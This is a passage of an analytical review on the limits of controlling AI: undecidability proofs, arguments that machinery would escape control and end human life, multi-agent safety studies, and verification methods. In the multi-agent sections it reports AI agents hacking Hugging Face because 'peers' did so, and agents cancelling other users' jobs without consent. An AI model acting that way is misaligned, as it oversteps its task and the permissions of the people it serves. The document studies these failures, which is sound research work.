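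They divide containment into two tasks. A function Harm(R, D) determines whether a program R, given input D, will harm humans. It must do so without causing harm itself, so it cannot just run R in the world to find out. A second function, Control(R, D), lets the program run if and only if it is harmless.

To show that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and has two lines:

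1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() is a routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. T runs in isolation, so running it cannot hurt anyone. If T halts, the computer goes on to run HarmHumans(), but if T runs forever, the computer never reaches that routine. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts.

If Harm existed, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether T halts on I, they would apply Harm to HaltHarm with T and I as its input. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether T halts on I for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because its decisions to allow or block programs would reveal the same answers.

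Finally, Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence. They assume that it could run any program, that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program and data, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require solving every case of HaltHarm.

Little in the proof depends on intelligence. Ordinary laptops can run any program that fits in their memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". They acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They do not think it is obvious that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

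### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about properties of a program's behavior, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, rather than of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which resembles HaltHarm. Take a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program with no output at all lacks it. For any T and I, write a new program that first runs T on I, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like q. If T halts, the new program has the property. If T runs for ever, the new program never produces anything, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that detected the property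 would therefore solve the halting problem. (If a program with no output does have the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

Even simple-looking questions about programs can be undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues give the examples of whether a password checker accepts exactly one password and whether two programs halt on the same inputs. By contrast, an algorithm can easily determine whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, because that depends only on the program's text. Gumbau Mezquita argues that safety is undecidable because it concerns what a system does.

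### From prediction to control

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, use the halting problem to study whether an AI agent that changes as it learns will eventually settle on constant answers. They imagine an agent that simulates some program as part of its internal processing. If the program halts, the agent's answers become constant, and otherwise they keep changing. No general method can tell whether agents will settle on constant answers, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

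They conclude from this that AI behaviour is unpredictable and uncontrollable, and that steering it is impossible "for exactly the same reason". The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), describes perfect alignment as mathematically unattainable but allows for "some degree of soft controllability". The researchers hope to achieve this with a mixture of agents that have different aims and keep one another in check.

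An unpredictable system is not necessarily uncontrollable. A timer can end any program after an hour, even if no one can tell whether the program would ever halt by itself. Halting is therefore one of the easiest properties to control, although it is the original example of an undecidable one. Similarly, an agent's owner could make its answers settle down by stopping its learning on a chosen date.

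Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms covering ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. They argue that a sufficiently general AI will encounter such statements and have to rely on rules of thumb, with unpredictable results. They add that a supervising system would have the same weakness. But a supervisor that only has to stop a car at red lights does not need to be able to prove every true statement of arithmetic.

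### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate of safety might not last if the system can change its own code. Haider illustrates this with an imaginary AI called Deep Thought 1, which acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and which has to design a more powerful successor. To approve the successor's reasoning in general, it would have to prove that anything the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. Deep Thought 1 therefore cannot give general approval even to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, though it can check any particular proof that such a successor produces.

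Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result using Rice's theorem. Let x be the current program and Φ the rule by which it rewrites itself, so that Φ(x) is the next version. The effect of Φ may depend on what a program does but not on how its code is written. Φ preserves a program's status if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. No algorithm can decide whether this holds for every x if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe both before and after the change. The proof treats keeping the same status under Φ as a property of what x does.

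Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe, and such a system is no longer a general intelligence. Adding a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would have to be a general AI itself. A third could supervise the second, but the last supervisor in the chain would always be uncertified.

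The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers with an even number. Let Φ add 1 to all of a program's answers if the program answers 0 to the input 0, and add 2 to all of them otherwise. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. It makes the program that always answers 0 unsafe, and a program with no output still has none.

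Yet anyone who knows that a program is safe can check whether its next version will be by running the program on the input 0. If the answer is not 0, the next version is safe. A program that always answers 2 will become one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that it will always be safe. The undecidable cases in Gumbau Mezquita's proof involve programs whose present safety is unknown.

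The conclusion does hold for other rules. Φ could treat a program's answer to 0 as the code number of a second program, and make the next version give odd answers if that second program ever halts. Knowing that the current version is safe would then not help to establish whether the next one is. So whether a changing system can keep its certificate depends on which changes it can make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts a version of this point, noting that the theorem need not apply if designers permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve itself. The paper also states that its results do not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

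### Every program and this program

Yampolskiy's paper quotes an objection from Yudkowsky that applies to all arguments of this kind. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every design anyone could ever think of, so "it only takes a single counterexample" to refute it.

The theorems of Turing and Rice show that no single algorithm gives the right answer for all programs. They do not rule out any particular design or establish how hard the question is for the program a developer wants to use. For example, it is easy to see that a countdown from ten will halt. Developers also choose which programs to build, so they can favour ones that are easy to check, an approach covered in a later section.

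An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows the difference. A *Turing machine* is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules with a fixed number of states. Of the machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape, the *busy beaver* is the one that writes the most symbols. Whether a machine is a busy beaver is undecidable in general. In 2016 even the five-state busy beaver was unknown. The best candidate, found in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but researchers had been unable to analyse about 40 other machines. Alfonseca and colleagues suggested that if such small machines were this hard to understand, a superintelligence would be harder.

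In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the candidate from 1989 was the winner. No general method is possible, so the participants wrote programs that each recognised some of the ways a machine can run for ever, and they dealt with the last few machines individually.

This is only partly reassuring. It took 35 years to confirm the winner among machines whose rules fit on a few lines, and a language model has billions of parameters. Any given method of proof also fails for some individual programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program will run forever, but Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. A checker that relied on them could therefore never prove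 that HaltHarm is safe with this program as T, even though HaltHarm would be harmless. Gumbau Mezquita is right that some safe systems have no proof of safety, but it does not follow that useful systems are among them.

Rice's theorem may not apply to language models as developers now deploy them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that the theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A model that accepts a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision is not such a system, and in principle people could check it by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of a thousand tokens, so this check is impractical, though not logically impossible. An agent that can store files and run other programs has much more memory, so the idealised theory describes it better.

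Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check any one finite system, but replies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The result is again about every case, but a hospital needs a certificate only for the chatbot it uses and the versions that will replace it.

### Checkers that can refuse

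The containment proof also depends on Alfonseca and colleagues' requirement that Control stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A weaker checker could allow a program only if it had a proof that the program was harmless. It would refuse HaltHarm in many cases where T never halts, but those refusals would lose nothing useful, since the program would compute for ever without reaching its second line.

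Agarwal argues that no checker can be *sound*, *complete* and *tractable* for systems that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, but that a checker can have any two of these properties. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe system, a complete checker never rejects a safe system, and a tractable checker has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. For example, a checker can be sound and tractable but incomplete if it rejects every system it cannot show to be safe.

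How much this matters depends on which safe systems the checker refuses. In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 internal units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The checker carried a whole range of values through the network, layer by layer, and calculated a guaranteed minimum for the output. It could certify the network on up to 49% of the region, but from 64% upwards the result was inconclusive. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid.

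Requiring agents to prove that each action is safe before taking it would have a similar drawback. Gumbau Mezquita points out that they could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long for the checker. A medical chatbot under such a rule might have to withhold good advice.

One of Agarwal's two arguments for the three-way limit is weaker than the other. It concerns two systems that output 1 whenever the input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, which is 0.04 in one system and 0.06 in the other. Only systems with a threshold of 0.05 or less count as safe. The two respond identically to every input outside the gap between 0.04 and 0.06, so any finite set of tests might fail to tell them apart. This limits people who can only try inputs and look at outputs, but a checker that can read the system's parameters can look up the threshold. Agarwal's experiment also shows that a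 finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. The other argument concerns how the effort needed to check a network grows with its size, and it applies even to checkers that can see everything inside.

### What would separate partial from full control

Rice's theorem and the containment proof apply to "never states a dose" as well as to "never harms anyone". Replacing HarmHumans() with a routine that prints "take 2 mg" turns the containment proof into a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever state that dose. So if undecidability ruled out full control, it would also rule out partial control.

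Yet a hospital could stop its chatbot from ever showing a patient a digit by running a filter that deletes digits from every reply. The filter would work on any program, and nobody would have to predict the program's output. It has two advantages unrelated to Rice's theorem. The hospital can tell from the reply itself, before the patient sees it, whether it contains a digit, and the filter can always satisfy the rule by deleting any digits it finds.

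It is difficult to guarantee that a medical chatbot will never cause harm, because the effect of a reply depends partly on what the patient does next, and no reply is always harmless. Wu and colleagues found that even recommending nothing can lead to severe harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a safe response always exists. Their Control procedure disables any program that would do harm, and they treat disabling it as always safe. It may not be. In Yampolskiy's example, cutting a car's power in the middle of a motorway could kill the passenger.

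Another difference is that demands can conflict. Full control means meeting all the demands that matter at once, and demands that are easy to meet separately may be impossible to meet together. The hospital can ban digits or require the chatbot to give a crisis line's number in figures, but it can't do both in the same reply. The doctor who could not hold both the drug and its by-product at one unit faced the same kind of limit, and that case involved no undecidable question.

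An argument that rules out full control but not partial control would therefore have to show that people cannot recognise some kinds of harm in time, that no safe fallback exists, or that people need conflicting things from a system. These are claims about particular systems and the world they act in, so they could be true of a medical chatbot but false of a noughts-and-crosses program.

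## The view that effects in the world escape any controller

A hospital that dictated every word its chatbot wrote would still not control what patients did after reading it. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, a philosopher whom Ellen calls his mentor, have built a general argument on this gap between outputs and downstream effects. They consider machinery that learns, makes and repairs its own parts, and no longer needs people. Nobody has built such machinery, but they argue that if it existed, neither people nor the machinery itself could keep its effects safe for long. Most of their argument concerns the physical limits of measuring and correcting, whereas the containment proof concerned undecidable questions about programs.

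### Five steps and their limits

Ellen breaks the control of effects into five steps, which a controller repeats for as long as it runs. The controller senses its surroundings, models them, simulates how effects will spread, compares the predicted effects with a standard, and acts to correct any difference. He thinks each step has limits, though he states most of them as questions for researchers.

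Sensors are never exact, and in a *chaotic* system small errors grow quickly. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an insect population. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible, next year's share is 4x(1 − x). Suppose the true share is 30%, but a survey puts it at 30.01%. Even if the survey team knows the formula exactly, its forecast soon becomes useless:

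| Year | True population | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00% | 30.01% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 47.5% |
| 11 | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 14.7% |
| 14 | 4.6% | 100.0% |

As long as the error is small, it doubles every year on average, so a survey a thousand times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about ten years.

Other aspects of the same system are easy to predict, even without an accurate survey. From almost any starting point, the population is below a quarter of its maximum in one year out of three over the long run. Will Petillo draws a similar contrast in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the argument that Ellen helped to edit. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, whereas small errors in tracking three bodies that orbit one another grow exponentially. Petillo asks which of these the world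 more closely resembles. The answer may well differ from one effect of AI to another.

A model has to leave things out, and some of them may matter. A reply in the discussion of Petillo's post gives the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and had already tightened control in response to two crashes of Max aircraft. In the reply's hypothetical account, one worker forgets some bolts because of a text message, and another misses the mistake after a quarrel at home. Engineers' models of aircraft don't include such events. Learning machinery is even harder to model, because a complete model would have to include what the machinery will learn from future inputs.

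A formula can sometimes give the result of a long process directly, but some processes have no such shortcut, and a simulation must work through every step. This takes time, and a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute.

To compare effects, someone has to put them on a common scale. If a chatbot's advice prevents ten seizures and causes one overdose, no measurement can settle whether that is good enough. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them, for instance by making people more willing to let AI act on its own.

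Corrections can come too late. An error that doubles every hour is about a thousand times as large after ten hours, and by then it may be too big for the controller to reverse. Some effects, such as a death, cannot be reversed however quickly the controller acts.

Ellen adds that monitoring has effects too. Tracking everything that one circuit does to its surroundings would take many more circuits, each with its own effects to track. No controller could finish that task, but many controllers, such as thermostats, don't need to. Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete, and he asks whether the control that is possible is enough.

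### The aeroplane

How much control people need depends on what they want to control. Ellen distinguishes the localized control that engineers build into a product from comprehensive control of a technology's long-term effects on the whole world. He imagines the Wright brothers asking, before they built their aeroplane, how to keep it safe. As flight engineers, they would have focused on effects they could measure on the spot, such as how the wings responded, and they could have tested whether the risk of a crash was acceptably low. But they could not have guaranteed anything about how aeroplanes would affect society, and would not have predicted, for example, that aeroplanes would one day drop nuclear bombs.

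But the example also counts against demanding comprehensive guarantees, because aviation never had any. People dealt with many of its effects as they appeared, through air traffic control, noise limits and treaties. Ellen answers that people build aeroplanes and can stop building the ones that harm them, but would lose that power over machinery that builds itself.

### Substrate-needs convergence

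Ellen and Landry also claim that such machinery would eventually kill everyone, whatever goals its makers gave it. They call this *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the idea, defines it as the theory that evolutionary pressure will push the machinery to expand until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life.

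The argument describes a process like natural selection. The machinery's parts vary as it copies, repairs and retrains them. Some variations happen to have effects that help a part last or multiply, such as drawing more power or getting past a check undetected. Those parts become more common, even if nothing in the machinery aims at growth. The conditions that suit machines differ from those that suit people. For example, factories make silicon chips using temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Over time, selection therefore moves the planet towards conditions in which people cannot live. According to Ellen, controls may slow this process but cannot stop it, because selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part persist, while a controller can correct only the effects it detects. Petillo compares the parts that escape control to cancer cells that survive the immune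 system.

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that keeping the machinery away from people would not solve the problem. The barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because even a momentary hole could let through something that multiplies. Ellen cites an estimate by Landry that selection would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

Ellen separates convergence from a weaker claim, that unsafe effects are *uncontainable*, meaning that nobody can obtain a sound statistical guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below a chosen limit. Convergence means that this chance approaches 100% over time. People can accept that effects are uncontainable and still reject convergence, because a risk that nobody can prove is below 1% might be zero. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone is enough reason never to build such machinery.

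A risk of catastrophe that never reaches zero does not by itself make catastrophe certain in the long run. If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in each later one, the total never exceeds 2%, however long the machinery runs. The total approaches certainty only if the risk does not fall too fast. Ellen and Landry believe that selection would keep the risk from falling, and most of their critics' objections concern this step.

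### Objections and replies

One commenter on Petillo's post agreed that some error is inevitable but saw no reason why errors had to accumulate. The commenter argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within the systems' limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this. Ellen agreed that backups work well for stored data and in aeronautics, where the software does not keep changing, but doubted that they would work as well for machinery that constantly rewrites its programs and rebuilds its hardware. He also argued that while random errors may cancel out, selection would favour errors that help parts persist.

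Critics also argue that feedback can correct what nobody predicted, and the insect model supports this. A population at 75% of its maximum stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but any small deviation from that level roughly doubles each year. Suppose a controller surveys the insects every year, with an error of at most 0.1 percentage points, and adds or removes enough of them to bring the survey figure back to 75%. After the first correction, the true population will never be more than about 0.2 points from the target. The controller can do this indefinitely, even though chaos prevents it from forecasting an uncontrolled population 20 years ahead. If it made a correction only once every ten years, the same survey error could grow about a thousandfold between corrections, and the population would no longer stay near the target. Chaos therefore does not rule out control by someone who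 can measure the right quantity and act on it often enough.

Another commenter, Dakara, suggested that a superintelligence could protect its own values with a hundred or more layers of defence. If one layer malfunctioned, the others would report it and the system would replace it. If each layer independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all hundred failing would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a shared flaw had a one in a thousand chance of disabling every layer, the overall risk would be at least one in a thousand, however many layers there were.

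Landry replied that he was not asking for perfect prediction. He claimed that even a superintelligence could not predict some critical things at all, including whether its own existence would lead to human extinction within a few hundred years. He based this on a result like Rice's theorem, which again does not settle the question for one particular machine. He also argued that more powerful machinery would need a more powerful control system, whose own mistakes would be more dangerous.

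Petillo tried to reduce the dispute to a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ.

Here y is the AI's effect on the world, which is good when positive, and x is its capability. The exponent a is how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If b is greater than a, the effect is bad whenever x is above 1. With a = 2 and b = 3, for example, an AI of capability 2 has an effect of 4 − 8 = −4. The argument also requires that an AI with capability below 1 be too weak to do anything important, such as preventing others from building a dangerous AI. Petillo was not sure how anyone could prove either condition.

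The formula makes the second condition look stronger than it is. If the control system starts out a thousand times as powerful, so that y = 1000x² − x³, the effect stays positive until x reaches 1,000. An AI might do a great deal of good before then, even though the amount that needs controlling still grows faster than the capacity to control it.

Some critics doubted that selection always wins. Dakara pointed out that people are having fewer children, although evolution favours reproduction. Another critic noted that India's Hindu majority has never accepted eating cows, which suggests that a culture can restrain itself for a very long time. Ellen replied that cows and people need almost the same conditions, and that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal to keep people alive.

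Petillo's post presents the argument as plausible but does not try to prove that the control needed exceeds the control possible. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen answered that people might not recognise an unfamiliar proof, and asked for readers willing to spend time on the premises first. This reply gives outsiders nothing to check, although mathematicians do sometimes take years to accept a new kind of proof. Another critic thought the argument might show that safe AI was impossible in practice but not logically impossible. Ellen responded that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

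Without that proof, convergence is a scenario that depends on an unsupported comparison between the strengths of selection and control. The claim that nobody can guarantee safety for centuries is much easier to accept, but it is also true of many technologies that people have decided to keep.

### From one system to many

Großmann argues that effects can escape control without any self-reproducing machinery. He says alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. Even an aligned group may do harm through the people and institutions it affects. One of his examples is a program that sends police to districts with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the program sends even more officers. Research he cites shows that this loop can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.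 Designers can penalise a system for its side effects, but Großmann thinks this is much harder in society than in a controlled setting.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that individual behaviour does not determine group results. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, depending on how they divided their requests. The prompts gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and a different number each in others, but the full set of prompts was identical in the two conditions. With OpenAI's Sol model, groups that shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Yet the agents chose option A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Someone who examined the agents one at a time would have seen almost no difference. The effect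 depends on the model, since Anthropic's Haiku chose A in every condition.

Other agents can also give an agent a reason to misbehave. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its intended task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also highlights the agent's appeal to what its peers were doing.

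Großmann acknowledges that none of the group studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Such studies can still test a weaker claim, that agents with the same training behave worse in a group than alone.

### Teams with a shared goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found evidence for this claim across 12 tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why this happens by comparing single agents with teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

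In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who could not message one another.

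With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, where the agents wrote a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who tested teams on only one of these tasks would have badly misjudged how they performed on the other.

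Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists use to explain why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Coders tended to stick to their own part, even when they saw failures they would have fixed if working alone. The researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. After they adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage over teams fell from 24 points to 4. This adjustment cannot prove what caused the gap, and the connection was weaker in the news task.

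Their experiments with remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed how the teams worked and observed the results. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder took responsibility for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams' sepsis programs back to the level of the single agents' programs for every model. In the news task it closed most of the gap, except with Opus 4.6, where 8 points remained.

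These results come from one company's models, and the study assumes that a single agent strikes the right balance between safety and cost. Within those limits, the results support Großmann's claim that controlling each agent is not enough. They also show that people can regain much of the lost control by changing how a team is organised.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study all worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that share a resource but each serve a different person. It compares these teams with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

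In one setting, agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64%, teams whose agents could message one another averaged 30%, and teams that could not communicate averaged 7%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

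The OpenAI and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that controlled the group's total output better was therefore taking control away from individual users.

Some failures occurred because an agent acted before reading its messages. In another setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5%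 of reruns with no changes.

In a third setting, patients' agents competed for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions. So separate agents do not always do worse than one, but what improves their results depends on the setting. A lead agent helped teams share the computing budget, but giving one agent sole power to place the group order barely helped.

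Each remedy also needs somebody with the authority to impose it. A clinic can change its booking software, and a laboratory can appoint a lead agent. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents belonging to different people meet in a shared workspace, they may have no lead and no common instructions.

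## The view that chosen properties can be guaranteed by design

A chatbot's makers might be able to build it so that it is guaranteed to have a few chosen properties, even if nobody can control everything it brings about. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They want similar assurances for learned systems. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that checks every program, but proponents reply that they only need to check the programs they decide to build.

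### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this reply in detail in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program J(i, o) that determines whether output o is acceptable for input i. Designers start with a few components that they have proved to have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

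Halting is the property that matters most to Melo and colleagues. One layer of a neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and show each output to the judge. It is then decidable whether the network always satisfies the judge, but the check is as impractical as trying every possible prompt.

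They therefore suggest running the judge as part of the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system emits a substitute that the judge accepts. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge, whatever the network does. Each reply takes more computing, and the system becomes less accurate whenever the network's own answer was better than the substitute. The method also needs an acceptable substitute for every input, which always exists for a rule against digits but may not exist for a rule against harm.

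Loops can break the guarantee. A language model keeps adding tokens until it generates a marker that ends the reply. It might never do so, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. If nothing limits that loop, the judge may never have a final output to examine.

Melo and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. The other is a reward with a time penalty that eventually exceeds anything the system could gain by continuing. The counter is more dependable because a trained system does not always maximise the reward its developers intended. Even with a counter, the judge has to examine every action before it takes effect and take earlier actions into account, because ten doses of a drug in a row may be unsafe even when a single dose is safe.

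Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting only makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

### Constrained decoding

One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. It might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. A final step that limits every output to between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability, but the estimate may still be wrong.

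*Constrained decoding* does the same for text. The developer first writes down the permitted format, such as a list of fixed replies or the layout of a form. The reply then grows one token at a time:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p, as usual.
2. A separate program works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a reply in the permitted format. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
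3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Each token v in A now has the probability p(v)/p(A), where p(A) is the total that the model originally gave to tokens in A.
4. The sampling program picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

The sampling program can never pick a token with a probability of zero, so every finished reply has the right format, though a reply cut off by the length limit may not. The model still determines the content. If a form has a date field, the model will fill it with a date, but the date may be wrong.

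Forcing replies into a fixed format can also make their content worse. Suppose a triage service permits only two replies, "Stay home" and "Go to hospital", and that each word is one token. Without constraints, the model starts half of its replies with "Stay" and half with "Go". After "Stay", it continues with "calm and call an ambulance" 98% of the time and with "home" 2%. After "Go", it always continues with "to hospital". With constraints, both first words are still allowed, but a reply that starts with "Stay" can only end with "home", so the model now tells half of all patients to stay home, up from 1%.

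The service could instead let the model write whole replies, then discard any in the wrong format. About 2% of the remaining replies would then be "Stay home", and getting a usable reply would take two attempts on average. But if only one in a million of the model's natural replies had the right format, getting a usable one would take about a million attempts. The service would need fewer attempts if it chose a format close to what the model would write anyway, for instance by adding "Stay calm and call an ambulance" to the list.

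### Bounding a network's output

A mask or a judge acts on outputs as they appear. Verification instead establishes in advance what a network can output for any input in a given range. Suppose a very small network recommends a dose y on the basis of two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + 2h₂

The designers want to prove that the dose is always below 4. *Bound propagation*, which Agarwal's checker also used, carries ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Since x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The dose is therefore at most 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5.

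The same bound does not prove that the dose is always below 3, although it is. The true maximum is 2.5, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The bound is too high because h₁ can reach 1.5 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0. No input does both, but the method treats the two ranges as independent. Splitting the range of x₂ reduces the error:

| Range of x₂ | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | y at most |
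|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.75 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The three ranges cover every possible x₂, so the dose is always below 3. Splitting ranges takes little computation with two inputs, but with 100 inputs, halving each range once would create 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

Tighter methods need fewer splits because they keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. Over the whole range of inputs, h₁ is never more than 0.75(x₁ + x₂), and h₂ is never more than 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Adding the first to twice the second gives

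y ≤ 1 + 1.75x₁ − 0.25x₂,

which is at most 2.75. This proves that the dose is below 3 without any splitting, because the opposite effects of x₂ on the two units now partly cancel.

### What verification costs

A checker can also find the exact maximum. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, so this network has at most four combinations. In each one, y is a linear formula. But the number of combinations can double with every added unit. A network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

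Good verifiers skip most of these combinations, but probably no method can always do so. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks like this one is *NP-complete*. Once someone has found an input that makes a network break the rule, confirming it is quick. Nobody knows a method that always finds such an input quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

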